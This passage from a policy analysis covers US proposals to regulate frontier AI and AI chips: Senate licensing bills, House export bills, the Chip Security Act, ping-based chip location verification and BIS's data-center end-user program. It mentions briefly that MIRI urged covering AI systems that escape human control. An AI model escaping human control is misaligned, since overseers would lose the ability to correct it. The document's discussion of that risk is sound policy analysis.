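The framework remained an outline. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The bill would also have the Department of Energy gather test data to guide later rules (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). A year later, the two senators were pressing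 congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### The Romney framework

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a narrower plan to the four senators preparing the Senate's AI roadmap. Their letter addressed only the risk that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and it cited Jeff Alstott's testimony at the September 2023 hearing (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, 2024).

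The plan would cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the executive order's threshold, and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators did not adopt the order's much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, so a specialized model the size of AlphaFold 2 would be exempt, even if it were designed for work on viruses.

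Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have to report large purchases or large-scale use to the government and identify their customers, taking particular care with foreign ones. The senators suggested that "large" could mean the level in the executive order.

Developers would notify the government when developing a covered model and before training it. They would build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would need a license before release, and licenses could come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

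The senators offered four choices for the overseer:

- a coordinating body of several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks
- the Commerce Department, working through NIST and BIS
- the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information and supercomputers
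- a new agency

If Congress had adopted the hardware duties, reports of large purchases would have given the government a partial list of who held AI chips, while the inspections Shavit proposed would have needed a complete one. The reports would have come from companies selling or renting out the chips, which had less reason than a developer to hide a training run. But resellers would not have had to report later sales unless they also dealt in large quantities, and the plan included no way to check where the chips were.

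### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators asked for comments by May 17, 2024, then turned their plan into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). They introduced it on December 19, with Senator Maggie Hassan joining as a sponsor. At the September 2023 hearing, Hassan had called for AI to run only on hardware with built-in protections, but the bill contains no such requirement.

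The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. BIS, NIST, the Department of Energy and several security agencies would each have lent it staff. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office.

The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added radiological risks to the original four, but it weakened the duties on hardware. Instead of reporting large purchases or rentals, chip sellers and cloud providers would follow the office's know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign customers and report that they were doing so.

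Under those standards, a seller would collect the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and the location where the customer would use the product. The seller would also report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. The smuggler in Malaysia could have given the address of the data center he had rented for the inspection, and the bill did not require the seller to verify the location later.

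Under the bill, the owner of a data center capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would have to report its location and the owner's name. The executive order had also required the data center's total computing power. The order applied only to data centers with fast networking, whereas the bill listed it as an example of a feature they might have. The bill would have covered a building with 400 fixed sets, which the order would probably not have covered.

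Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to test it using an evaluation designed by the office. The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan), calls this a "take-home test." The test would compare a person's ability to create a threat with the model's help to their ability to create the same threat without it. The office that designed the test could then review the results and prohibit the release.

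The main differences among the three Senate proposals are these:

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Romney framework | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced general-purpose model or high-risk use | Training above 10²⁶ operations; large hardware sales or rentals | Training above 10²⁶ operations; large data center; chip or cloud sale to a foreign customer |
| Who has duties | Developers | Developers, hardware sellers and renters | Developers, data center owners, chip sellers, cloud providers |
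| Notice before training | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Control over release | License for developers, timing not specified | License, possibly with limits | Government may prohibit release |
| Enforcer | New independent body, perhaps with state attorneys general | One of four options | New Commerce office and the attorney general |
| Mechanism in the chip | None | None | None |

### Renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations

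Suppose a company rents 100,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for 30 days, just long enough for a training run above the threshold.

Under the Romney framework, a cloud provider would verify the identity of a company renting computing power to train a model and report the rental to the oversight body. The senators set no deadline for this report. The company would separately notify the same body before training began. Officials could then investigate discrepancies, such as a provider reporting a very large rental when the company had reported nothing. Once the model was finished, the company would undergo an evaluation and wait for a license.

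Under the December bill, the data center's owner would report the facility's existence, location and ownership, but not the customer. If the customer was an American company, the know-your-customer standards would not apply, and the provider would not have to tell anyone about the rental. The company would have no express duty to announce the run beforehand.

During development, the company would follow the office's standards for red-team tests and cybersecurity and report on its compliance. The office might first learn about the training run from those reports, depending on when it asked for them. However, the bill defined a covered model as one that is "accessible to users in the United States", which a model in training is not. A company might have argued that it owed no reports until release, although the bill also counted anyone taking steps to start a training run as a developer.

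The company would then evaluate the finished model and send the office its results with a written notice. If the office chose to review the model, it would have 90 days from accepting the notice to do so, and five more days to announce its decision. If the office refused, the company could request a second 90-day review or appeal to the commerce secretary, who would also have 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

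For a foreign company, the provider would also collect the customer information and report the rental if it seemed to threaten national security. A foreign company could probably avoid this by renting through an American subsidiary, since the bill treated any company organized under US law as a US person.

A smaller cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete the same run in about five months. A building with only those chips would be below the data center threshold at any bit length, so its owner would have nothing to report.

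A cloud provider could have supplied the information for the Romney framework from its billing records, with no change to the chips. A signed count of operations would have helped where a company trained on its own hardware, because the seller might have reported the purchase months or years earlier, and after that officials would have depended on the company to say what it was doing.

### The two House bills on exports

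The Senate proposals dealt mainly with releasing models to the public. In the House, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to control exports of AI models. He argued that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips to China but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have amended ECRA to let the president require Americans to get a Commerce Department license before exporting a covered AI system, including its weights, or helping others develop or use one. McCaul and three colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 8, 2024.

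The interim definition of a covered system listed the same dangerous abilities as the executive order but had no compute threshold. A small biological model outside the Senate bill could therefore have needed an export license, but the amount of compute used to train it would not have been enough to determine this. The commerce secretary would have had a year to write a final definition.

The committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on May 22. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action, and the full House never voted on the bill.

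The *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have let BIS require licenses for foreign customers who used controlled items over a network, including through the cloud, in ways that might seriously threaten national security. BIS does not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's examples of threatening uses included training dangerous AI models, accessing hacking tools and some uses of quantum computers.

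Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's author, told the House that under it "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). This overstated the bill's effect, because it gave BIS the power to regulate remote access but did not itself prohibit any. Gregory Meeks, who spoke for the Democrats, said the sponsors had adjusted the bill's scope in response to comments from the Biden administration.

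The bill went further than the cloud rule BIS proposed in January 2024, because it would have let BIS stop rentals as well as learn about them. But cloud providers had told BIS that they could not see what their customers were training, and the bill offered no solution. It did not set a size above which a rental would need a license, or require any record from the chip.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on September 9, 2024, but the Senate took no final action before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee.

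### Objections to the proposals

In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, praised the Romney framework but considered it too narrow. MIRI wanted it to cover systems that escape human control, since these could cause a catastrophe even if everyone using them meant well. The senators did not accept this advice. Their bill would have barred the new office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, though the office would have studied other dangers and reported on them to Congress.

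The compute threshold itself also drew objections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly become outdated, and that risk increasingly depends on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. The Romney framework called for regular reviews of the threshold. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would have recommended changes at least every two years, but Congress would have had to pass a new law to adopt them. Biden's order had let the Commerce Department update its thresholds directly.

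The sponsors expected complaints that oversight would protect large companies from competition. They wrote in their April letter that new requirements must not "bar new entrants", and stressed in a press release from Sen. Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, that the plan applied only to models "still yet to be developed". This was a good answer for companies training their own models, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100.

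The bill would still have applied to other small firms. Its know-your-customer standards had no minimum size, so they would have covered a small cloud provider with a single foreign customer. The bill also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. A startup that downloaded such a model and adapted it on eight chips would have had to follow the same red-team and cybersecurity standards as the company that trained the original, and to evaluate its own version before release.

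This would have been a particular problem for open models, which developers release so that others can adapt them. The cybersecurity standards were meant to prevent the theft of model weights, a goal that makes little sense when anyone can download them. Hodan Omaar had raised a similar concern about the BIS reporting proposal.

Open release is harder to regulate because a developer cannot recall the weights if someone later finds a dangerous use for them. The Romney framework's tiers would have let officials approve limited access while refusing open release. The bill expressly covered open-source releases but dropped the tiers, so the office could only allow or prohibit a deployment.

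Under the April framework, a developer could not have released a model until officials approved it. The sponsors replaced this license with what they called a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but it has a similar effect, since the office would have had to act to stop a release. Moran said the sponsors had received feedback from across the technology industry, though they did not tie this change to any particular comment in their announcement.

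In *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, the Foundation for American Innovation answered worries about innovation by pointing out that the act would only clarify what BIS could do, without imposing any controls. This is accurate, but it would not have reassured developers of open models. Posting weights online makes them available in every country at once, so a later license requirement could have ended open release for any model it covered.

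### The regulators proposed in late 2026

The sponsors of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act introduced it about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, too late for it to pass. Romney, one of the sponsors, then retired from the Senate. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records no action on the bill other than its introduction.

Its choice of regulator has lasted better. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

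Under the 2024 bill, the developer would have completed the government's test and submitted the answers. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have independent organizations do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test the models.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing plans of 2023 and April 2024, because it would require developers to get approval before release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, as Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted. The act would cover models that companies use only internally, whereas the 2024 bill applied to releases outside the developer's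 custody.

The SAFE AI Act would give a much larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The 2024 bill would have let the institute offer developers advice and technical help. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing them. Computing power is one of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably limit training compute, and it would then need a way to check how much a company had used. Its evaluators would be inside the company and could ask to see the records. Neither the Romney framework nor the 2024 bill would have given officials that opportunity.

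## On-chip security from the Senate roadmap of May 2024 to the Chip Security Act

On May 15, 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its AI roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The group's members, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, were the four recipients of the Romney letter. The roadmap devotes half a sentence to on-chip mechanisms.

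The senators encouraged the relevant Senate committees to investigate whether AI's growing capabilities called for new legal authorities. As part of this, the committees would look into "the feasibility of options to implement on-chip security mechanisms" in the most advanced AI chips. The senators imposed no duty on BIS or chipmakers and gave the committees no deadline.

The senators also didn't specify what the mechanisms should do. Seven months earlier, BIS had asked specifically for a way to keep chips from working together in the numbers needed for frontier training. The senators' phrase could cover that, but it could also cover an operating license, a location check, or ordinary protection against hackers. The phrase comes directly after a description of BIS's power over exports, so they probably had export enforcement in mind.

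The senators also asked in the roadmap for money to update BIS's computer systems, buy data analysis software and ensure it had enough staff. This funding would have helped BIS, which had about 300 employees, with or without changes to the chips.

### How the idea may have reached the senators

The working group held nine AI Insight Forums in the fall of 2023, where senators met with more than 150 experts. The senators link some of the roadmap's recommendations to these forums. For example, they report that participants proposed several ways to regulate risky models, including by the amount of computation. They name no source for the idea of on-chip security.

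Some forum participants had an interest in on-chip security. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, attended the first forum on September 13, 2023. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended a forum on innovation on October 24, and his institute recommended hardware rules to BIS a few months later. Their attendance does not show that either raised the idea. By May 2024, Senate staff could also have found it in the October 2023 chip rule or in the papers from CNAS and RAND.

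### What advocates asked Congress to add

The Future of Life Institute replied to the roadmap on June 17, 2024. It worried that leaving the details to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) asked Congress to require secure hardware in chips used to train advanced AI systems, and to make such hardware a condition of licenses to export high-end chips to restricted countries. It also asked Congress to fund BIS to develop and deploy on-chip governance.

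The training requirement would have applied to data centers inside the United States, where an export condition has no effect. The institute generally set its threshold for the most advanced systems at around 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the executive order's, and thought fewer than ten existing systems would exceed it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the following month, took almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

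Congress had no tested standard for such hardware, and CNAS had estimated that the strongest protections would take up to four years to develop. The December 2024 Senate bill included neither requirement.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

In spring 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill that would have added two functions to exported AI chips. One would verify the chip's location, and the other would keep the chip from starting up if its owner lacked the proper export license, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The second function resembled the operating license that CNAS had proposed.

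Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* with Foster and other cosponsors on May 15, 2025. Only location verification was an immediate requirement in the bill. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month.

The sponsors were responding to smuggling cases. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

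The House bill would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every chip and computer in categories 3A090 and 4A090, and in some related categories, before export to any foreign country, including allies. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, but only techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law.

Exporters with a license or other authorization would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that:

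- a chip was somewhere other than the location in the application
- someone had diverted it to a different user
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for instance by faking its location

Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Such a record would have given officials something like the directory of chip owners that Shavit proposed in 2023, at least for exported chips.

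The sponsors left more ambitious functions for later. Within a year, Commerce would study ways to check what a chip is doing ("workload verification") and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. It would then have to require, within another two years, any additional mechanism it found appropriate. The study could therefore have led to a mandate for something like the CNAS license or a check on large training runs.

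In return, the bill would require Commerce to recommend ways to loosen export rules for chips with approved mechanisms, but Commerce would not have to adopt them. BIS had made a similarly uncertain offer to makers of fixed sets.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

To locate a chip by signal delay, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took. The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place.

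Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

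For a server in Singapore, the shortest possible round trips through fiber are roughly:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Kuala Lumpur but moves them to Shenzhen, and a server in Singapore requires a reply from the chips within 10 milliseconds. The company could leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the server's messages, but the signal would still have to reach China and return, which would take too long. Even over a radio or laser link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, a signal can travel at most 1,500 kilometers and back in 10 milliseconds, and all of mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

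The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds. A chip in Hanoi might miss that deadline because of ordinary network delays. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area, but a late or missing reply alone does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip, because the connection may be slow or the owner may have switched the chip off.

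The chip's private key is a more serious weakness. A laboratory that extracted the key from a chip in China could copy it to a computer in Malaysia, which would then answer location checks on time in the chip's place. Location verification therefore depends on the same root of trust as the earlier proposals, although an attacker would have to extract a separate key from each chip.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors signal delay over GPS. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake, and export enforcement usually only needs to establish a chip's country or region. The paper estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

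### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of locating exported chips in their 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise explained the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner published on October 30, 2026.

CSET examined physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and methods that use signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure, and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

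They compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is plausible, since a server can message thousands of chips for little more than the cost of reaching one, while inspectors have to travel to each site.

A simulation cannot show how smugglers would respond, however. Feldgoise said that tracking would make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but that no one could know how much. He also acknowledged that ping-based verification had serious limitations. Inspections would still be useful for following up on ping results. If 500 chips stopped responding to pings on time, for example, BIS could send an inspector to the data center that was supposed to hold them.

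CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that met all four criteria. Exporters could choose inspections if their customers refused tracking software, but they could not choose a method that fell short of the criteria just because it was convenient.

### What changed in the House committee's version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by a vote of 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version treated on-site audits and company attestations as chip security mechanisms, alongside ping-based verification. An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, unlike the signed report that a chip produces. Commerce could therefore satisfy the act without requiring any new function in a chip.

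This change began well before the vote. A House draft from July 2025 had already listed audits and company certifications as options.

The committee also gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days to impose the requirement. The mechanism now had to show reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, and no longer had to verify location specifically.

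In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objected to the longer deadline and to the description of audits as "periodic". A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman wanted random or very short-notice inspections. The Malaysian case, in which a smuggler passed an inspection before shipping the chips to China, supports this argument. The word "periodic" would allow Commerce to order surprise audits but would not require them.

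The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms. The budget office does not count new conditions on an export license as a mandate on business, because companies have no presumed right to a license.

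### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga revised the text again to add it to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, would give Commerce more discretion than his original bill:

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
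| Accepted methods | Location verification fitted before export | Audits, attestations, ping-based verification and others, as Commerce decides |
| Study of workload verification | Required | Not mentioned |
| Additional mechanisms Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Exemption to protect US competitiveness | None | Possible, with notice to Congress |

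Commerce would study the options, consult industry and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then have to impose a requirement only to the extent that its recommendations supported one. The requirement could vary by region and by company, so a small reseller in Southeast Asia might face ping-based checks while an American cloud company in Europe submitted attestations.

An American company could use attestations only if Commerce found that the company kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit a company that runs its own data centers abroad, but one that sells chips to a foreign buyer would usually lack that control.

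The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). Commerce also could not read the law as requiring it to make companies change their hardware for location verification. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centers.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the legislation, goes too far in claiming that the legislation "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The amendment would not order Commerce to require one, but it would preserve whatever enforcement powers Commerce has under other laws.

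By this point, the legislation was very different from what BIS had sought in October 2023, a limit on how many chips could train a model together. The original Chip Security Act would have required Commerce to study what chips were doing. The amendment would require a way to find out whether companies' chips had gone missing, but a diverted chip could still work at full speed.

### Industry's objection and NVIDIA's own software

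The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, warned BIS in 2024 that on-chip mechanisms would drive away foreign buyers. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

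Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026. He said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the act's requirements. When technical safeguards came up, he recalled, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request to confirm it. As a cosponsor of the act, he has an interest in presenting the technology as ready.

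NVIDIA's products give his account some support. Reuters reported in 2025 that the company had publicly claimed it could not track its chips after selling them. It later built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software used the chips' security features, and customers could choose whether to install it. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

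This software makes it hard to call it "infeasible" to locate chips whose owners cooperate. Calling it "untested" is fairer, because a smuggler would not install optional software and might spend heavily to defeat a compulsory version. That objection is weaker against a law that lets Commerce accept audits or attestations instead.

The association's warning about foreign buyers had some basis. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over security risks in its H20 chips (Fortune, 2025). They cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed US experts who supposedly said that NVIDIA could already locate its chips and disable them remotely. The bill had not passed, and its immediate requirement did not include remote disabling. But Beijing also wanted to depend less on American chips, so its reaction does not show how buyers in Europe or Japan would respond.

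In August 2025, a senior Trump administration official said the government was discussing similar measures, namely software or physical changes to help track chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

### Chips that stay where they should be

A chip can be in its approved location and still serve a prohibited user. A critic in Tech Policy Press gave the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would answer a ping equally quickly in both cases.

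Location verification could reveal chips that have left their approved data centers, but not chips that Chinese customers use over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation in the United States, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Investigators also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

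Location verification would not have established who controlled Megaspeed either. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that companies shipped chips to Megaspeed without a license because the company was Singaporean on paper. On November 16, 2026, the administration issued a rule that required licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips it could not buy.

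### The defense bill in December 2026

The sponsors hoped to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August 2025, Huizenga had drafted an amendment for the previous year's defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the new bill. In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act.

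On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking NVIDIA chips into China. The same day, Politico reported that committee chairman Tim Scott had for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members wanted to include them in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

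As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. If Congress enacted the June amendment at the end of that month, Commerce would have until the end of December 2027 to issue its final rule.

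## Securing data centers instead of chips: the 2024 validated end-user rule and its successors

The Chip Security Act would make exporters account for AI chips after shipping them abroad. BIS had already tried to do this without changing the chips, by setting conditions on the data centers that house them. On September 30, 2024, it announced the Data Center Validated End User program (Data Center VEU). BIS would vet a foreign data center once and then let it receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment, as long as the operator met conditions on security, customers, reporting and inspections.

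BIS had given a similar status to trusted companies in China since at least 2007, and later to one in India. Samsung and SK hynix, for example, could bring almost any controlled American equipment they needed into their memory-chip factories in China, except the most advanced lithography machines.

The new version was open to data centers in any country where AI chip exports required a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. In 2024 the eligible countries were mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no license for AI chips, so they had no reason to apply.

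### What an applicant had to disclose

Suppose a Saudi cloud company wanted 8,000 H100s, worth about $272 million at the 2022 price, for a new data center near Riyadh. The company or its supplier could apply for validated end-user status by writing to BIS. The rule's text in the Federal Register lists what the application had to contain.

The company would first describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or organizations on the Entity List. It would then list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this. It would also list the chips it wanted and explain why it needed them.

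Most of the application concerned security. The company had to describe the guards and monitoring at each site, its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines, its network layout, and its plans for handling incidents. A cloud provider also had to explain how it identified customers and controlled their access. The company had to state in a "technology control plan" how much computing power each intended use required.

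The company would have to show how it would keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. For some operators this could have been the most expensive condition, because it applied to the whole data center, not just the AI chips.

BIS expected ten applications and estimated that each would take 29.4 minutes of paperwork, a figure from its ordinary licensing system. Nobody could assemble a cybersecurity plan, a customer list and a supply-chain review in half an hour, so the estimate is a poor guide to the actual burden.

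The Saudi government would also have to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. A well-run company could therefore fail to qualify because its government would not cooperate.

The End-User Review Committee would decide on the application. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The committee would consider the company's export record, its ties to other companies and Saudi Arabia's own export controls, and could ask to inspect the site before approving it. If the committee refused, the company could still apply for ordinary licenses.

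### Shipments, reports and inspections

If the committee approved the company, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. BIS's examples of conditions in the Federal Register included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List and not providing computing power above a set threshold to organizations or countries of concern. Two years later, BIS applied a threshold of that kind to data centers worldwide.

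Before the first shipment, the exporter would obtain the company's signed certification that it would follow the rules. The exporter would also notify the company in writing of what it was shipping, either for each shipment or for several together. The company could use the chips only at its own approved facilities. It could not resell them to another Saudi company, and it would need specific permission to send them to another country.

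Twice a year, by January 15 and July 15, the company would send BIS:

- an inventory of the chips and other items it had received
- the dates of receipt and who had received them
- a description of how it was using its computing power
- a list of its customers and what each was using

The company would also have to report any important change promptly, keep records and allow US officials to make on-site checks. The rule set no minimum number of visits.

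Suppose a manager secretly sends 500 of the chips to China on July 1. The report due on July 15 covers only January through June, so the first report to cover the loss is due on January 15, 198 days after the chips left. In that time, 500 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times the number used to train GPT-3. If the manager then falsified the inventory, BIS might not notice until an inspection.

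An inspection could be quick. If 500 of the 8,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 36 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, by the formula Shavit used for training logs. This assumes the company has no warning and can't produce convincing substitutes. Getting an inspector to Riyadh and arranging access would be the expensive parts.

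If officials discovered the missing chips, they could revise, suspend or revoke the company's status. The company would then need individual licenses for further purchases, and it might never get them. The 500 chips in China and the other 7,500 would keep working. Under the CNAS proposal, the issuer could instead let the operating licenses on all of them expire.

### What officials could learn from the building and from the chip

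The Data Center VEU rule did not require attestation by the chips or location verification. Each would have given officials information that the program could not, but the operator's disclosures covered several subjects about which a chip has no information at all:

| What officials want to know | Data Center VEU | Attestation by the chip | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | Operator's inventory; on-site reviews | No information | Country or region, in favorable conditions |
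| Whether its firmware is genuine | No specific check | Yes | Not by itself |
| Who owns the data center and rents the chips | Operator's disclosures | No information | No information |
| What customers are doing | Operator's description, twice a year | No information without further functions | No information |
| Who could deceive them | Operator, or customers who deceive the operator | Someone who extracts the chip's key | Someone who extracts the chip's key |
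| How soon a missing chip would show | At the next honest report or inspection | Only if officials expect regular contact | Soon after it misses a check |

An owner can lie in a report with almost no technical effort, whereas hiding 500 missing chips from location checks would require extracting 500 private keys. Daily location checks could also raise an alarm within a day or two, instead of six months. An inspector might still have to travel to Riyadh to find out why the chips had missed their checks.

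Signed reports from every chip would let BIS check an inventory quickly, but they would not show where the chips were. Combining them with signal-delay measurements could show that, for example, 8,000 genuine chips were probably in the right region. BIS would still depend on the operator's customer list and records to learn whether a Chinese company was using 2,000 of them through the cloud.

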